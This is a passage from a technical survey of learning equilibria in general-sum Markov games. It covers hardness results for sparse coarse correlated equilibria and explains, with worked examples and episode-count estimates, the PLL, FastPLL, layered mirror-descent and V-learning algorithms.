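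This hardness argument requires both the graphs and the costs to be adversarial. If only one of them is, efficient algorithms with low regret exist. The problem is also easier when the adversary uses few graphs. With G different graphs, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues obtain regret that grows like G√T, which is sublinear as long as G grows more slowly than √T. They also report that Even-Dar and colleagues retracted a 2004 hardness claim, which Brown still cites as an earlier result.

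### What Brown's theorem implies for games

In a game, a single opponent can create all the processes in the reduction from 3-SAT. Each of her actions specifies which answer wins and which state follows if the player gives the other answer, so 2S actions are enough. She can't choose the initial state, so the game needs an extra first step in which she picks the first variable. Brown therefore states the corollary for games with H ≥ 4, although the theorem already holds for H = 3.

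The corollary shows that any decentralised algorithm that reaches an approximate CCE in polynomial time when all players use it must, against some sequence of opponents' policies, have regret larger than T^(1−δ) · poly(S) for every δ > 0. An efficient learner therefore can't offer the guarantee that Hedge offers in one-shot games, and a proof that it reaches equilibrium has to use something about how the opponents behave. BILL can still compute an equilibrium in polynomial time with a simulator.

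### Too few episodes to learn

Even with unlimited computing power, a player with bandit feedback may need exponentially many episodes to achieve low regret. One example is a game that works like a combination lock. It has H steps, with two states at each step, and the player has two actions. Her opponent has a secret sequence of H actions that stays the same in every episode. At each step, one state is good and the other is bad. Play starts in the good state, and at every later step of each episode the opponent tosses a coin to decide which state is good. The secret action in a good state leads to the next good state. The wrong action in a good state, or any action in a bad state, leads to the next bad state. The player earns 1 only if she plays the secret action in the good state at step H.

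Whatever she does, the states she sees look like coin tosses, so they reveal nothing about the secret sequence. Each episode tests one of 2^H sequences. For H = 30 she needs about half a billion episodes on average to find the right one, while the fixed policy that plays the secret sequence would have earned 1 in every episode. The opponent can do this with a Markov policy in each episode and only four actions, one for each way of assigning a next state to each of the player's two actions.

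Yorulmaz and colleagues credit Tian and colleagues (2021) and Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) with showing barriers to learning against adversarial opponents. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) point out in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that the exponential bound of Liu, Wang and Jin does not apply if the opponents reveal their policies after every episode. In the lock game, a player who saw one of these policies would learn the whole sequence. The DORIS algorithm achieves regret that grows like √T in that setting, but it needs exponential memory because it keeps a weight for every policy under consideration.

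### When everyone runs the same algorithm

The opponents in these proofs behave in peculiar ways that a player who only meets copies of her own algorithm might never encounter. But Foster and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient algorithm gives every player low regret even when all players run it independently, if regret counts deviations to history-dependent policies.

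A player's regret depends on which deviations are allowed. In a variant of their example, player 1 earns 1/2 if player 2 chooses action 1 at step 1, and another 1/2 if the two players' actions match at step 2. Player 2 chooses action 1 at both steps in half the episodes and action 2 at both steps in the other half. Any Markov policy earns player 1 an average of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. But if she remembers her reward from step 1, she can infer player 2's action at step 2 and match it, which earns her an average of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. So if she plays a Markov policy, she has no regret against other Markov policies but a regret of 1/4 per episode against history-dependent ones. Erez and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for minimizing regret against Markov policies. When all players run it, each one's regret is at most of order T^(3/4), though running it requires knowledge of the game.

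Learners who randomise independently play a product policy in each episode, so if they all have low regret over T episodes, the uniform mixture of their T policies is an approximate CCE. Foster and colleagues call such an equilibrium sparse when T is not exponentially large. They proved that, unless PPAD = P, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sparse CCE made of Markov policies with error 1/poly, even for two players. This holds even if the algorithm knows the whole game and controls both players, so the difficulty does not come from missing information or poor coordination. Under ETH for PPAD, the problem remains hard even with constant error and quasipolynomially many policies.

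### How a deviator finds a Nash equilibrium

The proof shows that a sparse CCE must contain an approximate Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. It starts with a two-player one-shot game G that is hard to solve and builds a stochastic game in which the players play G for R rounds and average their rewards. The states serve only to show each player what the other has just done. The proof then considers a mixture of T product Markov policies that is an ε-approximate CCE of the stochastic game.

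Suppose a player knows the T policies but not which one the mixture drew for this episode. She starts with equal weight on each. After every round, she multiplies each policy's weight by the probability it gave to the action her opponent just played, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If there are two policies, which Dare with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, two Dares in a row raise the first one's weight from 0.5 to about 0.99. In each round she predicts the opponent's mixed strategy by averaging the policies with these weights, and plays a best response to the prediction.

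The total error of her predictions over the episode, measured by relative entropy, is at most log T. Her average payoff per round is therefore at most √(2 log T/R) below what she would get if she had known from the start which policy the mixture had drawn. With T = 1,000,000 policies and R ≈ 2,800 rounds, that gap is at most about 0.1.

But in an ε-approximate CCE she can gain at most ε by doing this, and so can the other player. Averaged over rounds and policies, neither player could gain more than ε + √(2 log T/R) by best responding to the other's actual strategy. So at some state in at least one round of one policy, both players' possible gains are at most twice this amount. The players randomise independently within a single policy, so their strategies there form an approximate Nash equilibrium of G. A Markov policy may use a different strategy at each state, so an algorithm can find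 the equilibrium by checking all T · R · S combinations of policy, round and state. The argument fails only if log T is comparable to R, that is, if T is exponential in the length of the game.

Learners with history-dependent policies could try to avoid this by punishing the deviator. If player 2 notices that player 1 has left the plan, she can choose actions that hurt player 1 for the rest of the episode. Foster and colleagues prevent such punishment by adding a third player, the "kibitzer" (Yiddish for an onlooker who gives advice). In each round the kibitzer names one of the other two players and an action for her. The kibitzer earns whatever that player would have gained by switching to that action, the named player loses the same amount, and the remaining player gets 0.

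The other two players can't push the kibitzer's payoff below zero, because the kibitzer always has an action whose gain is at least zero. They can avoid losses by best responding to each other, because then no advice would help. In equilibrium the kibitzer therefore earns close to nothing, so the other two are close to a Nash equilibrium of G for much of the episode. With three players, then, finding a sparse CCE is hard for history-dependent policies as well, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Foster and colleagues leave the two-player case open. The obvious approach fails in that case because Littman and Stone's algorithm finds exact Nash equilibria of repeated two-player games in polynomial time.

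When the game is unknown and has many players, hardness can be proved without any assumption about PPAD. For games of size polynomial in the number of players M, any algorithm that finds a sparse CCE with error of order 1/M needs 2^Ω(M) queries to the simulator. Players who learn by playing whole episodes therefore need exponentially many episodes. In one-shot games, however, a player's regret bound with bandit feedback does not depend on M.

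### Mixtures too large to guess

These results are consistent with the existence of efficient algorithms for computing a CCE. BILL's plan independently draws a recorded joint action for each state-step pair. With 1,000 records for each of 30 pairs, the plan is a mixture of 10^90 deterministic joint policies but can be written down with only 30,000 records. The deviator's method fails against this plan because the draws are independent, so the early ones give no information about the later ones.

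Players need a common seed to carry out such a plan, and having one also makes low regret easy to achieve. Suppose an algorithm finds an ε-approximate CCE in C/ε² episodes. The players can run it for the first T^(2/3) episodes, which gives an error of √C/T^(1/3), and then use the seed to follow the resulting plan. The first phase adds at most H · T^(2/3) to a player's regret, and the second adds at most √C · T^(2/3).

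Without a seed, independent learners can still reach a CCE if they play long enough. For players with full feedback, Yorulmaz and colleagues give an algorithm whose error after T episodes of self-play is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)), even against history-dependent deviations. With hidden constants set to 1, an error of 0.1 takes about 2,200 episodes for three steps and 2 × 10^10 for ten. A discounted game can be cut off early, so reaching error ε takes a number of episodes quasipolynomial in 1/ε. They also show that, under ETH for PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a sparse CCE of a discounted game for every error of the form 1/poly.

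### When one player controls the transitions

The hardness proofs for adversarial opponents rely on an opponent being able to change a player's transitions. In a single-controller game, every player's action may affect everyone's rewards, but only one player's action affects the next state. Suppose that in Go-or-Wait, player 1 alone decided whether step 2 took place in X or Y. Player 2 could then choose Go at step 1 without considering the future, because Go earns 1 more than Wait and her action doesn't affect the next state.

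The controller still has to plan ahead, but her transition probabilities stay the same from one episode to the next. For her policy, let d(s, b, h) be the probability that she is in state s at step h and plays b. Her expected reward in episode t is

Σ d(s, b, h) · rₜ(s, b, h), summed over all s, b and h,

where rₜ averages over the other players' actions. This is linear in d. The possible values of d satisfy linear constraints, which say that the probability of arriving in a state equals the probability of acting there. Instead of N^(SH) policies, the controller thus has S · N · H numbers to adjust, with a linear objective. In a general game this fails because the opponents change the constraints as well, so the same policy produces a different d in each episode.

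The other players, called followers, have an even simpler task because their actions don't change which states come up. A follower's best fixed policy against a sequence of opponents' policies is therefore the best fixed action at each state and step. Her regret is the sum of her regrets over these state-step pairs, so she can run a separate bandit learner at each one, using only the immediate rewards.

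Brown's Algorithm 4 combines the two. The controller runs an algorithm by Rosenberg and Mansour for decision processes with unknown but fixed transitions and adversarial rewards. Each follower runs a separate copy of Blum and Mansour's algorithm for every state and step, and records a reward of 0 when play does not reach that state. The controller and followers all restart their algorithms at regular intervals, as the learners in BILL do.

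By Brown's Theorem 7, with probability at least 1 − δ, drawing one of the joint policies played is then an ε-approximate NFCCE. The bound on the number of episodes is polynomial but large. With ten players, ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.1 per step, δ = 0.01 and hidden constants set to 1, the followers' part of the bound alone is about 8 × 10^12.

Each player's regret bound holds against arbitrary opponents, so this is ordinary no-regret learning and doesn't depend on self-play. The players need a common seed only afterwards, to pick the episode whose policies they will repeat. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach for discounted games and proves that finding a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-complete even when only one player controls the transitions.

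The guarantee in Theorem 7 covers only deviations in which a player commits to a Markov policy. The matching example, in which player 2 chooses the same action at both steps, is a single-controller game because neither player affects the transitions. In this game, a plan that mixes player 2's two policies can satisfy Brown's definition even though player 1 would gain 1/4 by remembering her first reward.

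## Separate learning at each state: the cost of a long horizon

BILL solves a game backwards from its last step, but it needs a simulator that can start in any state. Players who can only play whole episodes can imitate it by each running a separate learner at every state and step, and restarting the learners at early steps whenever the values at later steps change. Brown's main algorithm, Parallel Local Learning (PLL), works this way and reaches an EFCE, but it may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon.

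### Parallel Local Learning

For every pair of state and step, each player keeps a copy of Blum and Mansour's bandit algorithm, a count of visits, and an estimate of what she will earn from there to the end. At step h the estimate starts at H − h + 1, the most she could possibly earn. Every pair starts out unlocked. The players then proceed in epochs of L episodes each:

1. When play reaches a pair, each player takes the action that her copy for that pair proposes. She credits the copy with her immediate reward plus her current estimate for the next pair, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
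2. At the end of the epoch, the players find the last step at which some unlocked pair has passed a fixed number of visits. They lock every such pair at that step, and each player's new estimate for it is her average recorded reward there.
3. They reset all pairs at earlier steps, which means unlocking them, restarting their copies, and returning their counts to zero and their estimates to the maximum.
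4. If no unlocked pair has passed the threshold, they stop.

The players exchange no messages, but they all see the states, so they count the same visits and lock the same pairs at the same time.

The resets are necessary because the learners at earlier steps were using an outdated estimate. Even a small change in one player's rewards can lead the learners at a state to a different equilibrium, and play then moves to different states.

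In Go-or-Wait, with rewards in whole numbers, the estimates for X and Y both start at 7. Go therefore appears to be worth 1 + 7 = 8 and Wait 7, whatever the other player does, so both players learn to Go and Y locks at 3. Suppose the players visit X too rarely for it to lock too. After the reset, Go is worth 4, and Wait is worth 7 if the other player also Waits and 3 if she doesn't. If both players start by choosing each action with probability 1/2, Wait is worth 5 on average, so they move towards Wait, reach X and play Chicken there. If X then locks at 14/3, a third epoch locks the starting state, and a fourth locks nothing, which ends the algorithm. If the estimates had started at zero, Go would still have looked better than Wait in the first epoch, and the players might have had no reason to try X.

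### Counting the epochs

Let E_h be the number of epochs in which the players lock pairs at step h. Nothing resets the last step, so each of its S pairs locks at most once and E_H ≤ S. At an earlier step, a pair can lock only once between two resets, and a reset happens only when the players lock something at a later step. The first epoch always locks a pair at step H, because L is large enough for the most visited state at each step to pass the threshold. So each pair at step h locks at most E_{h+1} + … + E_H times, which gives

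E_h ≤ S · (E_{h+1} + … + E_H).

Adding the later epochs to both sides shows that

E_h + … + E_H ≤ (S + 1) · (E_{h+1} + … + E_H).

Each additional step thus multiplies the total by at most S + 1. At most S(S+1)^(H−1) epochs lock something, and one final epoch doesn't. This gives a limit slightly below Brown's bound of (S+1)^H + 1. With ten states, Brown's bound is 14,642 epochs for H = 4 and about 2.6 × 10^10 for H = 10.

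This is only an upper bound, and Brown gives no game that needs so many epochs. If all the pairs that matter at a step lock together, H + 1 epochs are enough. The bad case occurs when every newly locked pair sends play to a single new place, so the players discover the pairs at a step one by one and relearn all the earlier steps each time.

The epochs are also very long. With ten players, ten actions, ten states, four steps, ε = 0.1 per step, a failure probability of 0.01, and the hidden constant in Blum and Mansour's bound set to 1, Brown's formulas give about 10^30 episodes per epoch. The length is polynomial in S, N, H and 1/ε, and only logarithmic in the number of players. PLL's value is therefore theoretical. It shows that many players and a huge reward table do not, by themselves, make finding an EFCE intractable.

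### What the players end up with

For each pair independently, PLL's final plan draws one joint action at random from those played there since the pair's last reset. Brown proves that this plan is an ε-approximate EFCE with probability at least 1 − δ. Errors accumulate over the steps as in BILL, but PLL must also handle pairs that never locked.

With high probability, an epoch locks every pair whose expected frequency is at least ε/(8SH²), which is about one visit in 12,800 episodes in the example above. When the algorithm stops, the unlocked pairs are therefore rarely visited as long as everybody obeys the plan. A player who deviates might visit them often, but their estimates are still at the maximum and so overstate what she would earn there. Even by these estimates, she gains little from deviating. A player who obeys loses little from the overstatement, because she hardly ever reaches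 those pairs.

The average of all play since the first episode, by contrast, need not be an equilibrium, even with one player. In one example, action A at step 1 gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to state Y, while action B gives 0.1 and leads to state Z. At step 2, Y gives 0 and Z gives 1. Both states start with an estimate of 1, so in the first epoch the player learns to play A and gets 0.2 per episode. Y's estimate then locks at 0, and for the remaining three epochs she plays B and gets 1.1 per episode. Ignoring her occasional experiments, she averages 0.875, which is 0.225 less than if she had always played B. Longer epochs don't help, because the first epoch grows with the others. This doesn't affect PLL's plan, because the record for step 1 begins after the second epoch and contains only B.

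### When random play reaches every state

Brown's second algorithm, FastPLL, avoids the resets. It runs H epochs, one for each step from the last to the first. In the epoch for step h, the players choose uniformly at random at all earlier steps, learn at step h, and keep the learners at later steps running. Random play at the earlier steps brings them to every pair at step h often enough that they never have to return to a step they have finished.

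The running time is polynomial in S, N, H, 1/ε and 1/γ, where γ is the smallest probability that uniformly random play visits any given pair (not the discount factor). With γ = 0.02 and the other values unchanged, FastPLL needs about 2 × 10^18 episodes in total, while the bound for PLL is about 2 × 10^34.

Taken literally, Brown's condition fails in any game with a fixed starting state and at least one other state, because the other states have probability zero at step 1. Ignoring pairs of state and step that play can never reach fixes this. The condition then holds with a reasonable γ if chance strongly influences the game. For example, if at every step there is a 0.2 probability that the next state is drawn uniformly from ten states, regardless of what the players do, each of those states has a probability of at least 0.02 from step 2 on.

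The condition helps little when reaching a state takes a particular sequence of actions or the cooperation of many players. If only one of ten actions at each step keeps a player on the right path, random play reaches the end of the path with probability 1/1,000 for H = 4 and 10^(−9) for H = 10. Go-or-Wait has γ = 1/4 with two players but only about 1/1,000 with ten. In such games the exponential dependence returns through 1/γ, so FastPLL is efficient only where exploration is already easy.

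### Playing on with a common seed

Players with a common seed can use their separate records to repeat past joint actions, and so carry out the plan in all later episodes. Brown shows that each player's swap regret over the whole sequence then grows more slowly than T.

The rate again comes from balancing a player's loss while learning against her loss afterwards. PLL takes about C/ε⁶ episodes, where C does not depend on ε, so the two losses are equal when C/ε⁶ = εT. That gives ε = (C/T)^(1/7) and regret of order T^(6/7). FastPLL takes about C/ε⁴ episodes, and the same calculation gives T^(4/5).

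These rates are slow. To halve the average regret, players need 128 times as many episodes with PLL and 32 times as many with FastPLL, whereas under an ordinary √T bound they would need four times as many. For PLL, C also contains a factor of S^O(H). Both bounds assume self-play.

### Learning with nothing shared

In the algorithm of Yorulmaz and colleagues, the players use no seed, and the average of their play is itself an approximate CCE. They learn by mirror descent. At each state and step, a player chooses the action probabilities that minimise her predicted cost plus a penalty for moving away from her previous probabilities. A step size η sets the weight on the predicted cost, and hence how far she moves. With the usual entropy-based penalty, this is Hedge. Like Optimistic Hedge, the algorithm predicts the next values from the last ones. Yorulmaz and colleagues add 1/N to every probability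 inside the penalty, which keeps the penalty bounded even for strategies that never use some actions.

Their main idea is to use a different step size at each step of the game,

η_h = η₀ · T^(−α_h), with α_h = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1).

For H = 4, a million episodes and η₀ = 1, the step sizes for steps 1 to 4 are about 0.00002, 0.0006, 0.014 and 0.35. The players therefore hardly change their behaviour at step 1 and adapt quickly at step 4.

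A player's regret against a deviation equals the sum of her local regrets, one for each step. The local regret at step h compares her action probabilities with the deviation's at every possible history, weighted by the chance that she would have reached that history by deviating. These weights depend on what the others do at earlier steps, so they change between episodes, and she never observes them.

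In Go-or-Wait, a deviation to Wait leads player 1 to X only in episodes where player 2 also Waits. A learner at X could do well on average over all episodes but badly in those. But if the weights drift slowly, the usual regret bound holds with an extra term equal to the total drift divided by η_h. The earlier steps must therefore change slowly compared with the later ones.

### Why the horizon ends up in the exponent

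Ignoring factors that do not depend on T, the local regret at step h is at most

1/η_h + T · (η₁ + … + η_{h−1})/η_h + T · η_h · η_H².

The first term comes from starting with uniform play, the second from the drift of the weights, and the third from prediction errors, which arise because values change by an amount of order η_H from one episode to the next.

Let r = η_{h+1}/η_h be the ratio between the step sizes of neighbouring steps. The second term is then about T/r. The first term is largest at step 1, where it equals T/r if η₁ = r/T. The third is largest at step H, where it equals T/r if η_H = r^(−1/3). Since η_H = r^(H−1) · η₁, these two conditions give r^(−1/3) = r^(H−1) · r/T, or T = r^(H+1/3). All three terms are then of order T/r, so the average regret is of order 1/r = T^(−3/(3H+1)). Each additional step of the game therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed to reach average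 regret ε by about 1/ε.

The last column of the table uses the theorem's constants for ten players with ten actions each and the best choice of η₀.

| Steps H | Error after T episodes | Factor in episodes to halve the error | Episodes for ε = 0.1, constants set to 1 | Episodes for ε = 0.1, actual constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−3/4) | 2.5 | 22 | 5 × 10^4 |
| 4 | T^(−3/13) | 20 | 2 × 10^4 | 10^23 |
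| 10 | T^(−3/31) | 1,290 | 2 × 10^10 | 10^67 |

Here ε bounds the total gain from deviating. The bound does not depend on the number of states, because each player receives the value of every action at every state after every episode. In PLL, the exponential has base S, and ε appears with a fixed exponent.

Players can avoid the exponent if they accept a common random seed. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025), by Yorulmaz and Başar, also assumes full feedback, and its error shrinks almost as fast as 1/T for any fixed horizon. The method uses the same step size, 1/(24 · H^(3/2) · M), at every step of the game. But, as Yorulmaz and colleagues point out, methods of this kind give no guarantee on regret during learning, and the players need shared randomness afterwards to combine their past policies into an equilibrium.

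### When players see only their own episodes

Under partial feedback, the players have to estimate the values. They keep the same policies for a block of B episodes, and each player averages the total cost that followed each of her actions at each state and step. Then they all update as before, using the estimates instead of the exact values. Each player gives every action a probability of at least ζ/N so that all of them get tried. This raises her total cost by at most 2ζH² per episode, so Yorulmaz and colleagues set ζ = ε/(8H²), which limits the increase to ε/4. The number of episodes grows by a further factor of about NH⁶/(κε³), up to logarithms.

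The quantity κ comes from their reachability condition. Under any Markov policies that respect the minimum probabilities, play must reach every state at its step with probability at least κ. This is a much stronger requirement than Brown's γ, which concerns only uniformly random play. In Go-or-Wait with ε = 0.1, ζ is about 0.003, and a player may Wait with a probability of only 0.0016. If both do so, they reach X about 2.4 times in a million episodes. For the same game, γ is 1/4. This algorithm has no counterpart to PLL's optimistic estimates, which lead players to visit states they rarely see.

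Yorulmaz and colleagues tested both versions on four small games, including a congestion game and a public-goods game with three players. The largest gain from deviating fell in all four, over 1,000 episodes with full feedback and 500,000 with partial feedback. However, the games have only two or three steps, and every state has a probability of at least 0.05 whatever the players do, so they test neither a long horizon nor difficult exploration. The partial-feedback runs also used ζ = 0.05, while the theorem allows at most 1/32 for two steps and less for three. The experiments show that the method can work outside the theorem's settings, but they provide little evidence about the exponent.

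### Discounted games and the lower bound

In a discounted game, the players can learn for a limited number of steps and choose actions at random after that. Suppose the total error allowed is 0.1, with half for the steps after the cutoff and half for learning. With a discount factor of 0.5, six steps are enough, and learning takes about 2 × 10^8 episodes with constants set to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the players need 51 steps and about 10^67 episodes.

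For a fixed discount factor, the number of steps grows like log(1/ε), so the number of episodes is quasipolynomial in 1/ε. If ε is also fixed, the number of steps is constant and the number of episodes is polynomial in the number of players. The long horizon is therefore a problem only if ε has to shrink as the game grows.

Yorulmaz and colleagues show that, under ETH for PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute a sparse CCE in exactly that case. The error at which their lower bound applies depends on the discount factor and on the polynomial limit on the number of policies.

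The proof takes the finite game that Foster and colleagues built by repeating a hard one-shot game and adds a final state in which nothing more happens. Discounting would make later rounds count for less, so the proof shrinks the rewards of earlier rounds until all rounds count equally. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 steps, every reward then counts for 0.9^99 of its original value, or about 0.00003. An equilibrium of the discounted game has to be more accurate by the same factor to be useful in the original game. The number of steps is proportional to log n, where n is the number of actions in the one-shot game, so this factor is one over a polynomial in n.

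In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues stated ETH for PPAD in the strict form, which was refuted along with ETH a month later. Their proof uses the hypothesis only to get Rubinstein's quasipolynomial lower bound for two-player games. That bound also follows from the weaker form, which is still open, so their result holds under that form.

The upper and lower bounds do not match exactly. The theorem rules out polynomial time, while the algorithm takes quasipolynomial time with an unspecified constant in the exponent. Yorulmaz and colleagues list this gap as an open problem. The gap is wider for undiscounted games with a long horizon, where the known hardness result rules out mixtures of quasipolynomially many policies, but the layered algorithm may need a number of episodes exponential in H.

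## V-learning: an equilibrium in polynomially many episodes

PLL restarts the learners at early steps whenever an estimate at a later step changes, and Brown's bound on the number of restarts grows like S^H. V-learning, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, avoids restarts by having each learner give old experience less and less weight. This reduces the number of episodes to a polynomial in H, S and N, with only a logarithmic dependence on the number of players. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, and Mao and Başar (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, found close variants at the same time.

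### One value per state and step

For every pair of state s and step h, each player i keeps an estimate Vᵢ(s, h) of what she can earn from there to the end, a count of visits, and a bandit learner that chooses her actions there. The estimate starts at H − h + 1, the most she could earn, and the learner starts with equal probabilities. On the t-th visit to the pair, she does the following:

1. She draws an action from the learner's current probabilities and observes her reward r and the next state s′.
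2. She updates a running average, Ṽᵢ(s, h) ← (1 − α_t) · Ṽᵢ(s, h) + α_t · [ r + Vᵢ(s′, h+1) + β_t ], with step size α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t). Her new estimate Vᵢ(s, h) is the smaller of Ṽᵢ(s, h) and H − h + 1.
3. She credits the action with r + Vᵢ(s′, h+1), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the learner adjusts its probabilities.

The bonus β_t is of order √(H³N/t). It keeps the estimate too high while the pair has had few visits, so players keep returning to pairs they know little about. All players run this procedure at once, without exchanging messages. They need to see the states, but not one another's actions or rewards.

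If we set the hidden constant to 1 and ignore logarithms, the estimates for X and Y in Go-or-Wait both start at 7, as in PLL. The bonus for Y is so large at first that its estimate stays at 7 for about 70 visits, during which Go seems to be worth 8 and Wait 7. The estimate then starts to fall towards 3. X has had fewer visits, so its estimate stays high for longer, and Wait becomes attractive to a player who expects the other to Wait as well. In PLL, the players would now restart the learner at the first step, whereas in V-learning the early episodes, in which Y seemed to be worth 7, just lose their influence.

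Q-learning, the classic single-agent method, keeps a value for every state, step and action, and favours the action with the highest value. In a game, the reward depends on the joint action, so the natural extension has a table with S · H · N^M entries, and the players would have to try every joint action to fill it. V-learning keeps only one value per player for each state and step.

A player can't choose an action from one number per state, so V-learning uses the bandit learner to choose. The learner's rewards drift because the other players change their behaviour and the player's estimates of later states change. It therefore needs a regret guarantee that holds for any sequence of rewards, as in one-shot games. Jin and colleagues use follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), a family of methods that includes Hedge, but any bandit algorithm with a suitable guarantee works.

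### Why recent visits have to dominate

After t visits, the running average is a weighted average of what the player recorded on each visit. The weight of visit j is

α_t^j = α_j · (1 − α_{j+1}) · … · (1 − α_t),

where the upper j is an index and not a power. For H = 4, the first three step sizes are 1, 5/6 and 5/7. After three visits, the weights are therefore about 0.05, 0.24 and 0.71, whereas an ordinary average would give each visit 1/3. Since the first step size is 1, the initial estimate drops out at once, and only the bonuses keep later estimates high.

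Early visits should get little weight because their updates used estimates for step h + 1 that the player has since corrected. When an episode has ten steps, the latest tenth of the visits gets about two thirds of the weight.

The particular form of α_t also keeps errors from multiplying. An error in the value recorded on visit j affects every later estimate for the same pair. Its weights in all these estimates add up to

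α_j^j + α_{j+1}^j + α_{j+2}^j + … = 1 + 1/H.

An error can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H from each step to the one before it, and by less than e ≈ 2.72 over the whole episode. With an ordinary average, visit j would have weights 1/j, 1/(j+1), ..., whose sum over T visits grows like log(T/j). The same argument would allow errors to grow by a factor of up to log T at every step. With five steps and 625,000 episodes, the bound on the total growth would be about 420,000 instead of 2.5.

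Forgetting old visits makes the estimates noisier. An estimate after t visits rests mainly on the last t/H of them, so it is about as noisy as an ordinary average of t/H visits. The bandit learner must also keep its regret low under these weights for every t, so doing well overall but badly on recent visits is not enough.

### Carrying out the learned plan

V-learning produces a plan that the players reconstruct from their records, as follows:

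1. A common seed picks one of the T episodes at random. Call its number k.
2. When the players reach a state s at step h, they all look up t, the number of visits to that pair before episode k. The seed then picks one of these visits, with probability α_t^j for visit j.
3. Each player draws an action from the probabilities that her own learner used on that visit.
4. The players replace k with the number of the episode in which that visit took place, and go on to the next step.

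The episode number therefore decreases at every step, which matches how the estimates were computed. When a player updated her estimate for a pair, she used her estimate for the next state at the time, which was itself an average over still earlier visits. So, apart from the bonuses, her estimate for the starting state is an estimate of what this plan earns.

Suppose that two players play two rounds of Chicken (H = 2) and that the seed picks k = 5. Suppose also that they played (Dare, Careful) in both rounds of episodes 1 and 2, and (Careful, Dare) in both rounds of episodes 3 and 4. For the first round, the seed picks one of the four episodes with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50, respectively. If it picks episode 2, only episode 1 remains for the second round, so the players repeat (Dare, Careful). Given that it picks episode 3 or 4, they play (Careful, Dare) first and then switch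 to (Dare, Careful) with probability 5/8.

The advice for the second round depends on what happened in the first, so the plan is not Markov. The example also shows why the players need a common seed. If player 1 copied episode 2 and player 2 copied episode 3, both would Dare and earn nothing. Since all players see the same states, they have the same visit counts, and one random number shared before the episode is enough to make them copy the same episodes.

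Each player stores only her own past probabilities, which amount to at most on the order of H · S · N · T numbers. Learning a plan whose advice depends only on the state and the step requires a different algorithm.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players don't need the seed. Their payoffs always add up to the same constant, so if neither can gain more than ε by abandoning the common plan, neither can gain more than 2ε when they draw their episodes separately. The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

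### Why nobody gains much by deviating

Let Vᵢᵏ(s, h) be player i's value estimate at the start of episode k, and consider the plan that the players would follow from (s, h) onwards if the current episode number were k. The proof works backwards from the last step to show that, with high probability, Vᵢᵏ(s, h) is at least as large as anything player i could earn by deviating from this plan.

After the last step, both quantities are zero. Suppose the claim holds for step h + 1, and consider a pair at step h with t earlier visits:

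- The rewards and next states that the player recorded are random. Replacing them with their expected values changes the estimate by at most about √(H³/t).
- The bandit learner has low regret, so no fixed action would have done better on these visits by more than about √(H³N/t).
- The bonuses are large enough to cover both errors.
- By assumption, the estimates for step h + 1 on these visits were at least as large as what the player could earn by deviating from then on.

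A deviating player may remember what happened earlier in the episode and infer from it which visit the seed has picked, as a player could in the two rounds of Chicken. To cover this case, the proof assumes that after step h she learns exactly which visit the seed picked, which is more information than she really has. The bound holds even then, so it also covers every deviation that depends on the history.

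The proof then defines a second, lower estimate, which the players never compute. It follows the same update rule but subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. A similar induction shows that this estimate is at most what a player earns when everybody follows the plan. A player can therefore gain at most the difference between the two estimates by deviating.

Let Δ_hᵏ be the largest such gap for any player at the state that play reaches at step h of episode k. If the pair has had t earlier visits, in episodes k₁, …, k_t, then

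Δ_hᵏ ≤ Σⱼ α_t^j · Δ_{h+1}^{kⱼ} + a term of order √(H³N/t).

When we sum this bound over all episodes, each gap at step h + 1 counts at most 1 + 1/H times, by the property of the weights above. The last terms have the largest sum when the T visits are spread evenly over the S states, and that sum is of order √(H³SNT). First visits add at most HS. Over H steps, the factors of 1 + 1/H multiply to less than e, so the sum of the gaps at step 1 is of order H · √(H³SNT) = √(H⁵SNT). Since the seed picks k at random, a player's possible gain is at most the average gap, which is of order √(H⁵SN/T). Setting this equal to ε gives T of order H⁵SN/ε².

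### How many episodes the players need

The table lists the bounds from the three papers, without constants and logarithms. Here ε bounds the total gain from deviating.

| | Episodes for a CCE | Episodes for a CE |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | H⁵ · S · N/ε² | H⁵ · S · N²/ε² |
| Song and colleagues | H⁵ · S · N/ε² | H⁶ · S · N²/ε² |
| Mao and Başar | H⁶ · S · N/ε² | – |

For five steps, ten states, five actions and ε = 0.5, the CCE bound is 3,125 · 10 · 5/0.25 = 625,000 episodes. An earlier centralised algorithm, which estimates the rewards and transitions for every joint action, has a bound of H⁴ · S² · N^M/ε². For ten players, that is 2.4 trillion episodes.

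The number of players appears in V-learning's bound only because all players' estimates must be accurate at the same time. In the example, with a failure probability of 0.01, going from ten players to a thousand raises the logarithmic factor by about 18 per cent.

V-learning's bound is lower than PLL's by far more than constants could explain. For ten players, ten actions, ten states, four steps and a total error of 0.4, PLL's bound was about 2 × 10^34 episodes. V-learning's bound for a CE is 6.4 million episodes, before constants and logarithms.

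Even with a single decision-maker, any algorithm needs at least about H³ · S · N/ε² episodes, which is 25,000 in the first example. V-learning exceeds this lower bound by a factor of H². Jin and colleagues trace one factor of H to the step sizes, which base each estimate on only a fraction of the visits. They expect a sharper analysis of the learner's regret could remove the other.

### From coarse to full correlated equilibrium

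To reach a CE, the players change only the bandit learner, which must now have low swap regret under the weights α_t^j. Jin and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, build such a learner following Blum and Mansour, with one copy of FTRL for each action. Its regret is larger by a factor of √N, so the number of episodes grows by a factor of N. In the example, the bound rises from 625,000 episodes to about 3.1 million. Song and colleagues use a slightly different learner, which adds the extra factor of H in the table and raises their bound to 15.6 million.

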